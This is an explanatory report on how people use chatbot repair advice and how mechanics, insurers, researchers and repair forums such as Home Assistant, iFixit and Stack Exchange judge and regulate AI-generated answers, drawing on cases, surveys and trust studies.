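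In 2026, Bunnings began replacing the chatbot with Buddy, a new one it developed with Google Cloud. In its announcement, Bunnings promises that Buddy will give customers the "practical, expert advice" they know from its staff, and says that much of the guidance comes from its existing how-to articles. In Buddy's terms and conditions, Bunnings states that the guidance "does not constitute advice" and asks users to verify it with professionals. The terms do not mention licensed work. Any safeguard on the old chatbot would not automatically carry over to Buddy, and neither document reports a test of whether Buddy refers the plug question to an electrician.

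Terms like these may not free a company from responsibility. Inside Retail (2026) argues from the Bunnings case that Australian consumer law covers a shop chatbot's safety advice as well as its statements about refunds. Miller (2026), in *AI hallucinations and the dilemma of false or misleading information*, reports that Air Canada argued its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this, and the customer received compensation. However, Air Canada's chatbot had given false information about a discount, while the Bunnings instructions may have been correct, so a customer would more likely have to argue that a shop's step-by-step instructions imply that the job is legal.

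The reports do not describe any injury or establish whether the customer changed the plug. The case is the best documented of its kind because the question, the nature of the answer and the company's response are all public. It is also unusual because the company could change the chatbot's behaviour for every later customer, whereas a shop that sells a part cannot change the advice ChatGPT gives to an owner working in a garage.

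### Diagnoses that customers bring to the workshop

A mechanic should be a good check on a chatbot's diagnosis, unless the customer asks for a part and refuses to pay for a test. *Man Gets AutoZone Car Code. Then He Tries To Skip The Mechanic* (Gatollari) describes a TikTok video in which a technician who posts as Basshead Mechanic re-enacts such an encounter. Nobody has verified the original conversation.

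In the video, the customer's truck barely moves when he accelerates, and dashboard lights are flashing. AutoZone, a parts retailer, has given him a list of possible causes. He asks ChatGPT, which also names the cam sensor, a part that tells the engine computer the position of the camshaft. He wants the workshop to fit a new one. The mechanic suggests a diagnosis first, but the customer refuses to pay for it, so the mechanic fits the sensor without promising that it will help. The truck runs no better. The customer still has to pay for the sensor, and he accuses the workshop of lying.

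Whether or not it happened this way, real customers could easily make the same mistake. The man treats AutoZone and ChatGPT as two separate opinions that agree, but if he typed AutoZone's list into ChatGPT, both answers were based on the same evidence and the second added very little. A fault code for a cam sensor usually means that the computer did not receive the expected signal. Damaged wiring can cause this even when the sensor works, and in that case a new sensor would not fix the problem.

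His suspicion also has some basis, because a workshop earns money from diagnosis and a customer who can't judge the work has to trust that it's needed. That makes a free answer naming one cheap part attractive. The mechanic could have made the choice clearer by comparing the price of the test with the price of the sensor, which might not be needed.

Similar stories circulate widely. MotorBiscuit describes a video in which another mechanic, Gary Pace, plays a customer dictating the repair. One commenter in Motor1's *Man Asks Autozone Worker A Question. The Worker Recommends Lucas* recalls having to bring out ten filters for a customer who would rely only on ChatGPT. These accounts show that some people in the trade are annoyed, but they don't show how often the customers are wrong, because few mechanics would make a video about a customer whose chatbot had helped, as Cunningham's chatbot did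 with her Kia.

She brought a list of things to inspect, which left the mechanic free to find the cause, whereas the customer in the video had already chosen the repair. Drivers who want to use a chatbot before visiting a workshop would do better to bring a similar list.

### Search summaries

Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, reaches people who may not have chosen to consult a chatbot. MotorBiscuit reported that a driver printed an AI Overview, highlighted part of it and left it in front of the car's screen for the mechanic. The printout called for a thorough inspection of the serpentine belt, which drives several engine accessories, and of the pulleys and tensioner that guide it.

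The mechanic posted a photo on Reddit, where most replies were favourable. The most popular comment, with 6,400 likes, came from someone whose service writer, the person who takes down customers' requests, often left out important information. By comparison, a clear request to check the belts was welcome.

The summary did no harm because it recommended an inspection. But the MotorBiscuit writer, a former service adviser, points out that the note did not mention what had made the driver search. If the driver had heard a squeal only on cold mornings, that detail might have helped the mechanic more than the list of parts. Without it, the mechanic could find the belt in good condition and return the car with the noise unexplained.

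A summary that gave a torque figure for the wrong engine would be more dangerous, since it could look like a fact from a reliable page. The reader could catch the mistake by opening the source and checking which engine it covers. But there appears to be no well-documented case of a search summary causing damage in a repair.

### Answers that colleagues pass on

Wrong chatbot advice passed on by a colleague is even harder to document, and there seems to be no published case of it causing a repair to go wrong. The nearest evidence is a complaint on PPRuNe, a forum for professional pilots. In *Another AI success story*, First_Principal objects to members who presented chatbot output as authoritative, and finds this especially disturbing when senior members do it. Forums can at least make rules about such posts, but nobody moderates text messages between colleagues.

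In an invented example, a factory supervisor asks a chatbot why a pump motor keeps switching itself off, but gives the wrong model number. The chatbot suggests raising the overload setting (the current at which a protective device cuts the power) and warns that the motor's rating plate must allow it. The supervisor texts "raise the overload setting" to the night-shift electrician but leaves out the warning.

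The electrician sees only an instruction from someone who knows the plant, without the model number, the warning or any sign that a chatbot was involved. If the pump has a worn bearing, the higher setting may keep it running until the motor burns out. If the whole conversation were forwarded, the electrician might notice the wrong model number, and reading the rating plate would show whether the setting was allowed.

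### What is lost between the model and the user

In each of these routes, someone has to describe the problem to the model and understand its reply. A medical trial by University of Oxford researchers, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, measured how much can go wrong in those two steps.

The researchers wrote scenarios about ten medical conditions and gave them to three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action, such as calling a doctor, in 56.3%. The researchers then gave the scenarios to almost 1,300 volunteers, randomly assigning some to use one of the models and others to use any other source they liked. Most people in the second group used a search engine.

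The volunteers using chatbots identified the medical condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, those using other sources, mostly web searches, named the condition more than 40% of the time. The chatbot users did worse even though the models contained the relevant knowledge.

Some of the loss came from how volunteers described their scenarios to the model. They tended to give the details a few at a time, and small differences in wording changed the advice. Science News describes two people with the same scenario, a type of stroke that causes bleeding around the brain. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine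 and rest in a dark room, advice that could have been fatal.

Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, also reports that the models often named the right condition at some point in the conversation, but that by the end the person no longer considered it a real possibility. A driver could similarly overlook the correct diagnosis, a loose cable, if the chatbot named it third in a list of six causes.

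This trial was in medicine, and there appears to be no equivalent for repair, where the drop of 60 percentage points could be larger or smaller. It could be smaller because someone with a broken dishwasher can go back and look, take a reading, or try something and report the result, while the volunteers were only playing a role. But the volunteers had the relevant facts in writing, whereas an owner has to notice that the brake pedal feels soft and think it worth mentioning. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

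The Oxford team also had chatbots play the patients, and Blackburn reports that the models did far better with these simulated patients than with people. Researchers have also tested repair assistants with simulated users. Gil de Avalle and colleagues used scripted machine operators in their flowchart test, and Wang and colleagues used a simulated user with their fault trees. Real operators could well get worse results from the same assistants.

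A trial of chatbot repair advice would not be difficult to run. Researchers could plant the same faults in a set of old laptops, give half the volunteers a chatbot and the other half a search engine, and count how many in each group found the fault and how many broke something else. This would be more informative than another survey asking whether people felt the advice had worked.

### Why so few cases of damage are on record

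None of these cases includes a confirmed injury or machine damage known to have come from a chatbot's advice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and risk from AI, includes Inside Retail's *Bunnings addresses ‘illegal advice’ from its AI chatbot* (2025), which describes a hazard but no accident. Aviation workers can report safety problems in confidence to ASRS in the United States and CHIRP in Britain. No chatbot case from either scheme seems to have become widely known, but their files could contain some.

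Insurers' accounts of claims tend to describe what broke. The largest DIY claim in Allianz UK's *No room for AI when it comes to DIY* (2025) cost more than £14,600, after a homeowner drilled through a water pipe. The recorded cause is the drilling, and the claim could look the same if the homeowner had asked a chatbot where it was safe to drill.

People damaged their homes and appliances long before chatbots existed, so a broken appliance is weak evidence that the chatbot its owner consulted gave wrong advice. Insurance Business' *DIY disasters cost UK homeowners, but AI not the preferred solution* reports that 12% of respondents in the same Allianz research said they had broken an appliance while trying to repair it. Registered Gas Engineer's *DIY overconfidence fuels risks, say Gas Safe Register* (2025) reports that 38% of British adults admit regretting a job they were not qualified to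 do. The article attributes the problem to overconfidence and online tutorials, and does not mention AI.

Only 1% of people in the Allianz UK survey said they would turn to AI first for advice on jobs around the home. Aviva found at almost the same time that half of adults had used it for such jobs. Both results can be true if most people use a chatbot alongside a partner, a video or a shop assistant. If so, even the person who followed a wrong step would find it hard to tell which source it came from.

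Some people have good reason not to report a repair that went wrong. In Queensland, an owner who admits to replacing a plug is confessing to an offence, and the Queensland Government warns that an insurer may refuse a claim for a fire caused by illegal electrical work. An apprentice who followed a chatbot instead of the manual may not want to tell the workshop manager. A factory may investigate a motor failure thoroughly but have no reason to publish its findings.

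Cheaper mistakes leave little record. ConsumerAffairs reports that when AI's advice failed vehicle owners in the AmericanTrucks survey, 34% called a mechanic, 27% turned to YouTube or online forums, 19% asked friends or family and 4% gave up. The mechanic's invoice would list the part that fixed the car, but probably not the sensor the owner had already bought on the AI's advice. If an unnecessary new starter happens to fix the problem, as it could on the General Motors trucks with the loose nut, even the owner never learns that the advice was wrong.

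The short list of incidents is therefore only weak evidence that chatbot repair advice is safe. So many people use such advice that frequent deaths or fires would probably have drawn attention by now, but wasted parts, needless visits and damaged devices could be common without anyone counting them. Insurers could start counting them by asking on claim forms where the customer got the instructions.

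## Why novices accept and experienced technicians distrust the same answer

A driver may find a chatbot's explanation convincing and order a sensor, while a mechanic reading the same answer wants to know what anyone has measured. There appears to be no experiment that gave novices and experienced technicians identical repair answers, so any explanation of the difference has to rely on studies of other work and on what technicians say about chatbots.

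### How people judge an answer they can't check

Someone who doesn't know the subject has to judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well that works. They showed 301 people in the United States three language models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions, along with the models' explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants could not see the probability that the model had assigned to its answer.

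They rated the answers too highly. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so people used to better answers would guess too high.

That does not explain why the participants were so poor at telling good answers from bad ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's own probability was higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the correct one only about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' explanations left out most of the available information about which answers to doubt.

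Participants sensibly trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A chatbot that lists eight causes of a knocking noise may therefore seem more reliable than one that asks when the knocking happens.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Deferring to the model was reasonable for people with no knowledge of their own.

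Participants judged the answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, but their own answers did not improve, because they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. Such wording would probably help more in repair, where a driver who doubts an answer can measure the battery or ring a garage. When the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers said developers could train models to give explanations of this kind (UC Irvine, 2025).

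*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than a third of users verified what AI told them, and another in which 66% of employees trusted it without checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Correcting wrong advice during a repair may also take extra work, such as taking off a wheel.

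Checking does not catch every error. In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 people with programming experience assessed ChatGPT's answers to coding questions. They could run the code and read the official documentation, but they missed 39% of the incorrect answers. Seven said that the logical, thorough explanations had persuaded them. ChatGPT has improved greatly since then.

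### How much experience helps

Experience gives only partial protection against wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read breast scans with an AI's suggested rating beside each one. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of scans that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The two groups started within three points of each other, so experience mattered mostly when the advice was wrong.

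In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions with an AI's help. Overall, the public followed wrong suggestions more often, but the groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave only written reasoning. Chatbots mainly give written reasoning, so expertise may not protect people from their wrong advice, although the study could have missed a real difference.

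Direct evidence on maintenance workers is scarce, but there is some on other skilled operators. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested pilots who had to choose an airport. In one scenario, the software favoured Hanover, which was running out of capacity. The groups were small, but 13 of the 24 pilots who used one of three AI versions chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI.

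In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists relied more on an AI when they were short of time, while professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance. A mechanic with three cars waiting may therefore accept an answer they would question on a quiet afternoon.

### "It hasn't seen the car"

Technicians most often object that a chatbot has not examined the machine. Even ConsumerAffairs' *I used ChatGPT to help diagnose my truck repair*, which is broadly favourable, says ChatGPT cannot confirm a diagnosis.

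A chatbot has not seen the machine, which is a good reason not to treat its answer as a diagnosis. But neither has a colleague on the telephone, and technicians value those calls. Collision Repair Mag reports that 60.5% of trade workers in the Bourne AI survey turned to a colleague or supervisor when they needed information on a job. A colleague can ask the right questions and recognise when the caller's description doesn't make sense. If a chatbot did the same, much of this objection would no longer apply.

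The objection is also weak when the question is not about the condition of a particular machine. For example, explaining what a fault code means does not require hearing the engine.

### Long lists with no first test

Another complaint is that chatbots list possible causes without giving a useful place to start. In Rahman and colleagues' test of repair questions, answers about computers were often generic and left out critical next steps. But Inderjit Matharu, the London mechanic who reviewed ChatGPT's answers about cars, told Garage Talk that they followed "a logical diagnostic flow that a professional technician would recognise".

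An experienced mechanic can recognise a sensible order of checks and fill in what is missing from an answer. The mechanic knows roughly how likely each cause is on a common car and how long it takes to check, which is the information Breese and Heckerman's rule requires, and can sort a list of eight causes in a minute. A novice knows neither and may start with whichever part is cheapest to order. If longer answers also seem more trustworthy, novices are likely to be most impressed by long lists of causes, which are the answers they find hardest to use.

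A user can partly correct this fault by asking the chatbot which check is quickest and what result would rule out each cause, although the reply could also contain errors.

### Errors that only an expert would notice

Some wrong answers look wrong only to someone who already knows the right answer. One example is ChatGPT's advice to leave the cylinder head on a 4.0-litre Jeep engine.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in office work in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They asked 20 professionals to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out. Left to itself, the agent made up a substitute for the missing information from certain figures, then predicted it from the same figures. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless.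 Of the 15 people who produced a working model, 11 had this error.

People with more data-science experience more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions. Novices more often copied its output and struggled to evaluate it. Caution slowed the experts, who finished less of the task in the 30 minutes allowed. Repair advice can also be hard to evaluate. For example, fitting a new starter can solve the problem only because it happens to tighten the loose nut that was the real fault.

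The objection is weaker when a mechanic can quickly test the chatbot's answer. For example, spraying water at a door can show within minutes whether the chatbot is right about a leaking seal, even if the mechanic would never have thought of one. The objection is much stronger for torque figures and procedures, because the only safe way to check them is to read the service documentation, and a mechanic who has it open hardly needs the chatbot.

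People also overrate their own ability to spot errors. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it. They were members of the public rating their own knowledge, so the finding is weak evidence about a mechanic with twenty years' experience, but it is relevant to an owner who has changed a few batteries.

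### Who pays when the repair fails

A workshop is responsible for its repairs. Saha (2026), a trade columnist who works for an automotive data firm, tells repairers that an algorithm can guess what is wrong with a car, but that their value lies in physical checks, judgment and a repair under warranty. Unpaid repeat work is also common. In the Bourne AI survey, 49% of trade workers said they had callbacks or rework at least sometimes.

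The customer may blame the workshop even for a repair that the customer chose, as in the re-enacted dispute over a cam sensor.

A mechanic and an owner can be justified in responding differently to the same answer because they stand to gain and lose different amounts. Suppose that a chatbot's diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right. A workshop that acts on it without a test saves 10 minutes if it is right and loses 90 minutes of unpaid work if it is wrong. Skipping the test saves time on average only if the chance of being right is above 90%, so the mechanic should test first. An owner might save $115 if the diagnosis is right, which is the average saving per repair in the AmericanTrucks survey according to ConsumerAffairs, and waste $115 on a part if it is wrong. The owner saves money on average if the chance is above 50%, so can reasonably act on the diagnosis.

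The mechanic's refusal is therefore not evidence that the answer is wrong. But the owner's calculation holds only if a failed repair costs no more than the part. A failed brake repair could cause a crash, and a novice may not realise how much that changes the calculation.

### What the manual leaves out

*Talking About Machines* (1996) is the best account of what experienced technicians know. Its author, the anthropologist Julian Orr, studied Xerox photocopier technicians in the 1980s. He found that they solved their hardest problems by talking to each other. They told "war stories", short accounts of how someone had tracked down a baffling fault.

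Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* describes a misleading error code on a Xerox copier. Xerox had fitted a new circuit board that no longer burned out when a part called a dicorotron short-circuited. Instead, the copier crashed and showed the code E053. The manual's page for that code listed several components to replace, but not the dicorotron. Two technicians spent four hours on the fault and solved it by running the machine until it crashed with a second code, F066, whose page did lead to the dicorotrons.

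A modern assistant that relied on that manual would probably have failed in the same way. It could have found the right page for E053, quoted it accurately and still recommended the wrong parts. A program that checked the answer against the manual would not have caught the error.

Xerox's researchers built an AI system to help with diagnosis and showed it to technicians in 1991. The technicians called it ingenious but of little use, because it covered only common faults that they already knew how to fix. Experienced technicians could make the same complaint about chatbots today, but help with common faults is very useful to a novice.

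Orr's technicians tended to doubt anything the company sent them, whether or not it came from a computer, until other technicians had confirmed it in the field. They also disliked the manual's flowcharts, which gave instructions without reasons, and preferred the circuit diagrams, which let them reason about the machine. Someone with these habits would probably distrust a chatbot's unexplained instruction to replace a part, even if chatbots were much more accurate than they are.

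Knowledge missing from the manual can still be written down. After the AI system failed, the researchers built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and other technicians vetted. In an early trial in France, 40 technicians used Eureka and 40 similar technicians did not. After two months, the users' parts costs and time per job were both about 10% lower than the other group's. Brand takes these figures from Eureka's developers, so they may overstate the savings. Language models have probably learned many similar tips from repair forums, but mostly without comparable vetting.

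*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) describes a series of assistants that researchers tried out with operators and managers at two factories over about two years. The last version searched both the official documents and the operators' own reports of past faults, and kept the two separate in its answers. The operators knew things that no manual contained. For example, one had restarted a stuck filling line by pouring water over a canister.

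Participants generally expected newcomers to gain the most. One operator doubted that shared advice would help him, because products and line conditions kept changing and everyone had their own technique. The researchers suspect pride played a part, but he could also be right, since a tip that works for a foaming product may be useless for the next one. A manager thought asking an expert on the spot could be quicker. That depends on an expert being there. Another manager said the factory lost a few hours every week on problems someone had already solved.

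### Why blanket distrust is a mistake

Some technicians go further, such as the mechanic who re-enacted the cam-sensor dispute and wrote in his caption that "more often than not, AI is wrong", according to Gatollari. He may have seen many wrong answers, but a workshop is a poor place to measure how often they occur. In the AmericanTrucks survey, only about 6% of those who had used AI for a repair said the advice failed and they then called a mechanic. Most reported a successful fix and had no reason to tell a mechanic about it.

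Mechanics also have money at stake, because a workshop does not earn the $115 that an owner saves. MotorBiscuit reports that Gary Pace, the mechanic who plays a customer dictating a repair, complains in the same video that people use ChatGPT to look up prices for parts and labour. Pace also accepts that ChatGPT can give "a general idea", though some other mechanics would not.

People may judge machines more harshly than humans in any case. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts who made errors at the same rate. A mechanic may therefore hold a bad guess against ChatGPT for longer than against a colleague.

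Some technicians are pleasantly surprised by the answers, as Tim Singer was in the British trial of three chatbots. Others already rely on AI. Howard Penrose, who runs a maintenance engineering company, says his firm uses it heavily. His introduction to Reliamag's *How Chaos Engineers Use AI Without Letting It Run the Plant* recommends "not trust and verify", while the article itself, which he wrote with ChatGPT, gives the softer advice "Trust its insights, but always verify."

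Checking every answer is a sound rule for dangerous or expensive work, but few people will follow it all day. In the Bourne AI survey, more than half of the workers who stopped to look something up said it took at least 16 minutes. When they could not get a quick answer, 28% used their own judgment and accepted the risk of a mistake. A technician who rejects the chatbot may therefore end up guessing, which might be worse than using a fallible answer.

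People who distrust an AI also reject some of its correct advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tracked people's trust in an AI assistant from one decision to the next. People with high trust accepted more wrong advice, while people with low trust rejected more correct advice. The Kia owner's mechanic could have dismissed her ChatGPT checklist and spent a fifth visit looking for the leak. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI sometimes misled the pathologists but still improved their overall performance.

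### Learning which answers to trust

Being more suspicious of AI in general does not solve the problem. Ma and colleagues found that people who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was neither better nor worse. The study had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

People do not always reject an answer they doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that clinicians, mostly nurses, gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

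A more useful skill is knowing which kinds of question a chatbot tends to get right. Judging by the repair tests, it deserves more trust on the likely causes of a common symptom than on a procedure for one particular engine. In the programming study, ChatGPT's answers were fully correct for 55% of popular questions and 42% of unpopular ones, so a question's popularity is some guide but not enough reason to rely on the answer.

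Task difficulty also matters. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 industrial decision-makers answer questions about a factory using either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. The chatbot users found the work less demanding and were faster on the simpler tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool was consistently more accurate, and the participants did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for a decision. It seems sensible for technicians, too, to use the chatbot to find information quickly but base their decisions on the machine's own readings.

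Technicians can also learn from their results if they record them. A workshop could write down each chatbot diagnosis before anyone tests it, then add what fixed the machine. After a few months, it would know whether the chatbot was better at electrical faults than at noises, and on which makes. The record would have to include the jobs where the chatbot was right, which are easy to forget.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving people AI advice with a deliberate mistake in it to see whether they notice. A foreman could hand an apprentice a printed answer with the torque for the wrong engine, and step in before the apprentice acts on it. Some of the answers in the drill should be correct, because otherwise an apprentice who rejected everything would get full marks.

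## Repair forums that ban AI answers or require them to be checked

A driver who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis can ask about it on a repair forum, where experienced members read each other's answers and object to bad ones. This works less well if the forum's answers come from chatbots too. Some forums have therefore banned AI answers, while others allow them if the person posting has checked them.

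### Home Assistant's ban

Home Assistant is free software for controlling lights, heating and other home devices. Members of its forum help each other when a device or an automatic routine doesn't work. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT appeared, Home Assistant's *Want to help others?* barred members from using AI to help each other. The reason given was that AI answers are often wrong in subtle ways that only an expert would notice, and an expert would not need AI to write the answer. People who try a wrong answer may also think the mistake is their own.

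Members who post an AI answer without saying so face a ban. If they do credit the AI, moderators delete the post and issue a warning. Even telling someone to "ask ChatGPT" breaks the rule. Members who credit the AI are certain to lose the post, so they can fare worse than members who hide the source and go unnoticed, even though the heavier penalty for hiding it seems sensible.

The written rule has no exceptions, but moderators made one in the forum discussion, also titled *Want to help others?*. A member asked about a case in which someone had tested a solution from ChatGPT, found that it worked and posted it with credit to ChatGPT. Moderators replied that nobody would be punished for this, because the solution had been tested. Members objected that they should not have to read the replies to learn the rules, especially when a moderator had also told them simply not to use AI to answer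 questions.

A strict ban can exclude answers that work. One member found that code people had posted for searching a database did not work, and some of them admitted that they had not fully tested it. ChatGPT's version worked the first time, but the member had not yet posted it. But another member of *Want to help others?* pointed out that helpers often have to post an untested guess because they don't have the account or device needed to test it.

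Home Assistant promised to revisit the rule if AI improved. AI has improved a lot, but according to a reply in *Turn your AI chats into community knowledge before forums disappear!*, the official rules were still under revision in July 2026. In the working version, members may not answer questions with AI-generated content, but they may share projects that contain it if they disclose it. They may also use AI to translate or correct grammar. The reply does not mention the exception for tested answers.

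The 2023 announcement called AI answers wrong without qualification, which is no longer fair. Its point about subtle errors is more accurate today, because mistakes are harder to spot in a mostly correct answer.

### iFixit's checking rule

iFixit, the repair-guide company, lets members of its forum draft answers with AI. iFixit's *Community Guidelines* acknowledge that AI can produce a solid answer faster than a person can type one, but require anyone who uses it to check for accuracy and safety "100% of the time". Authors should also ask themselves whether the answer is helpful or too generic. Moderators can edit or delete a post that breaks the guidelines, and its author may lose reputation points or face a temporary suspension. Repeated offences lead to a ban from the whole site.

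The guidance's warning that AI never says "I don't know" is out of date. Current models sometimes do, though not reliably.

The rule suits an experienced technician who wants to save typing or write in a second language. It suits newcomers much less, because they may not know what needs checking. iFixit also awards reputation points for answers that other members find helpful, which gives people a reason to post many answers quickly.

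### The fuel pump and the generic answers

In *Possible AI answer bot?*, a discussion on iFixit's site, moderators and staff considered what to do about a member who appeared to be pasting in chatbot answers. Nick, a regular contributor, thought the answers probably came from AI because one read like so many others, and he then looked at three of the answers.

One answer was about replacing a car's fuel pump. On some cars, the mechanic reaches the pump through a small door above the fuel tank. On others, the tank has to come out, which is a far bigger job and means handling a heavy container of petrol under a raised car. The answer did not deal with this difference, though its steps could all have been correct for some other car. Nick could have worked out where the pump was, but he judged the answer unusable because the person asking might not know how to check.

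Nick considered the other two answers usable, although the member had posted them without adapting them to the question. Kris Rodriguez, who handled the case for iFixit, was torn. He agreed that AI had written the answers, but they were on topic, and he would have been more willing to ban the member for pasting the same text under several questions. Dan, a moderator, complained that the answers listed many possibilities instead of focusing on the problem. In a later case, another moderator reported answers that were too general for the question, though not wrong.

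Generic answers are a fault under iFixit's own guidelines even if they contain no errors, so Dan had the better case. They give people little they could not have got by asking a chatbot themselves, and they may make a question look settled to someone who could have answered it properly. But a long list of possible causes does much less harm than a wrong procedure, and a public comment asking for more detail seems a fairer first response than a ban. One member had already tried this with the person who posted the fuel-pump answer, and thought the later answers were slightly better.

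When Dan reported a second account that had posted a run of quick AI answers, Rodriguez banned it temporarily and planned to email its owner an explanation. Rodriguez said he partly hoped such people were trying to help, but that incorrect answers could make a bad repair problem much worse.

### The printer that would not turn on

Nick also tested how much the prompt matters. He gave ChatGPT a real question from someone whose printer would not turn on, even with a new power supply, and then kept adding information.

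| What Nick typed | What ChatGPT replied |
|---|---|
| The question, without the printer's model | Possible faults in the fuses, wiring, power button and main board, and a request for the model |
| The model, an Epson L3150 | Seven things to check, from a stuck button to faulty firmware |
| Nick's own answer, which recommended measuring the power supply's voltages | Steps for taking the measurements, with an expected output of about 24 volts |
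| A request to explain the reasoning in simple terms | An explanation that followed the power from the supply to the main board and control panel |

Nick blamed poor prompting and later wrote a prompting guide for the forum. But the largest improvement came when he gave ChatGPT a technician's answer. When he had told it which model he was asking about, it had only produced a longer list. A member who could not have written the technician's answer would have had nothing comparable to paste in. This supports Home Assistant's argument that the people who can get a good answer are mostly those who could write one.

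The improved reply still needed checking. Nick noticed that ChatGPT had priced his Southwire meter at $20–30, when it cost $40–50. He does not report comparing the 24-volt figure with Epson's specification. That figure matters far more, because an error in it could lead a practitioner to condemn a good power supply. ChatGPT also didn't tell the reader to unplug the printer when it moved between measuring voltages, which requires power, and testing wires for continuity, which requires the printer to be unplugged. An author checking the reply for safety would have to know enough to notice the missing instruction.

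### Who enforces the rule, and how fast

The moderators also disagreed about whose job enforcement was. One of them, oldturkey03, argued that they should handle AI answers themselves under the existing guidelines and that authors should declare any use of AI. Dan was happy to deal with one or two posts, but wanted iFixit to send a warning when someone had posted a dozen or more. Otherwise, he said, moderators would only be reacting to the problem.

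iFixit's staff have usually given people a chance to improve. According to Mehnert, they allowed authors about 24 to 48 hours to edit AI answers, but treated wildly inaccurate or irrelevant ones as spam. In a case from October 2024, Taus (2024) asked moderators to mark a member's existing answers as off topic and any later ones as spam.

Two days is a reasonable deadline for the author but a long wait for someone with a car in pieces. Moderators immediately remove only the obviously wrong answers, which readers are most likely to recognise anyway. An answer with a subtle mistake, such as leaving out the fuel tank, can stay up while its author decides whether to edit it.

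A public comment can warn readers sooner. Wheeler found a member who had posted four long, general answers within minutes, and replied to one that it was obviously AI-generated and deserved scepticism. He also asked the member to disclose AI use in future, so that the person with the problem would know the author probably could not explain or add to the answer. This is more useful than the label suggested in *Possible AI answer bot?*, which would only have advised caution, because someone who needs help with a fuel pump is unlikely to know which part of the answer to doubt.

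### How well forums recognise AI text

Bans depend on recognising AI text, and moderators often rely on its style. In *Are the chat-bots using us for practice?* on Green Building Advisor, a site about house construction and heating, DCcontrarian listed signs such as new accounts replying to threads that had been quiet for years, and four-paragraph comments that gave vague, not very correct advice and ended by recommending a professional. In *Is AI being used to respond to QA*, on the same site, a member pointed to a suspicious answer about a condensate drain but worried about wrongly accusing its author.

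Server Fault, a Stack Exchange question-and-answer site for people who run computer servers, set out a more formal method in *ChatGPT answers not permitted*. Its moderators would look for several long posts on unrelated subjects within a short time, and for a positive result from an AI detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

Stack Exchange then tested such detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release. In a May 2023 policy, reproduced by the user starball, the company told moderators that the detectors wrongly attributed 32% of these posts to AI, give or take 6 percentage points. Requiring more than one detector to agree reduced the false-alarm rate to about 12%, which the company still considered too high.

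Those figures understate the problem for a forum where people write most of the answers. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 answers and a detector catches 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 32%, it would also flag 288 of the 900 human answers, so people would have written about three-quarters of the 378 flagged answers.

The errors affected some groups more than others. Stack Exchange cited research in which detectors misjudged between about 45% and 80% of texts by non-native English speakers. On its own sites, users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their participation would predict, while users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. People who find English difficult may also have used ChatGPT more, so this does not prove that the detectors caused the difference. But the tests on old posts were reason enough to stop relying on detectors.

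Stack Exchange told moderators to accept only an author's admission as evidence that a post was AI-generated. Obvious leftovers, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as admissions. Moderators could still suspend people for repeated poor-quality posts. They were unhappy with the restriction, and one commented in *Timeline for Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts* (2023) that a policy against AI posts was impossible without an allowed way to identify them. Another, Cody Gray, objected that suspending people for low quality meant not telling them the real reason. The company has since marked the policy as historical.

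A forum can also accept that some AI posts will get through. In *No AI content rule*, a moderator of MacRumors, a forum for users of Apple products, explains that a post stays up if the moderators can't agree that AI wrote it.

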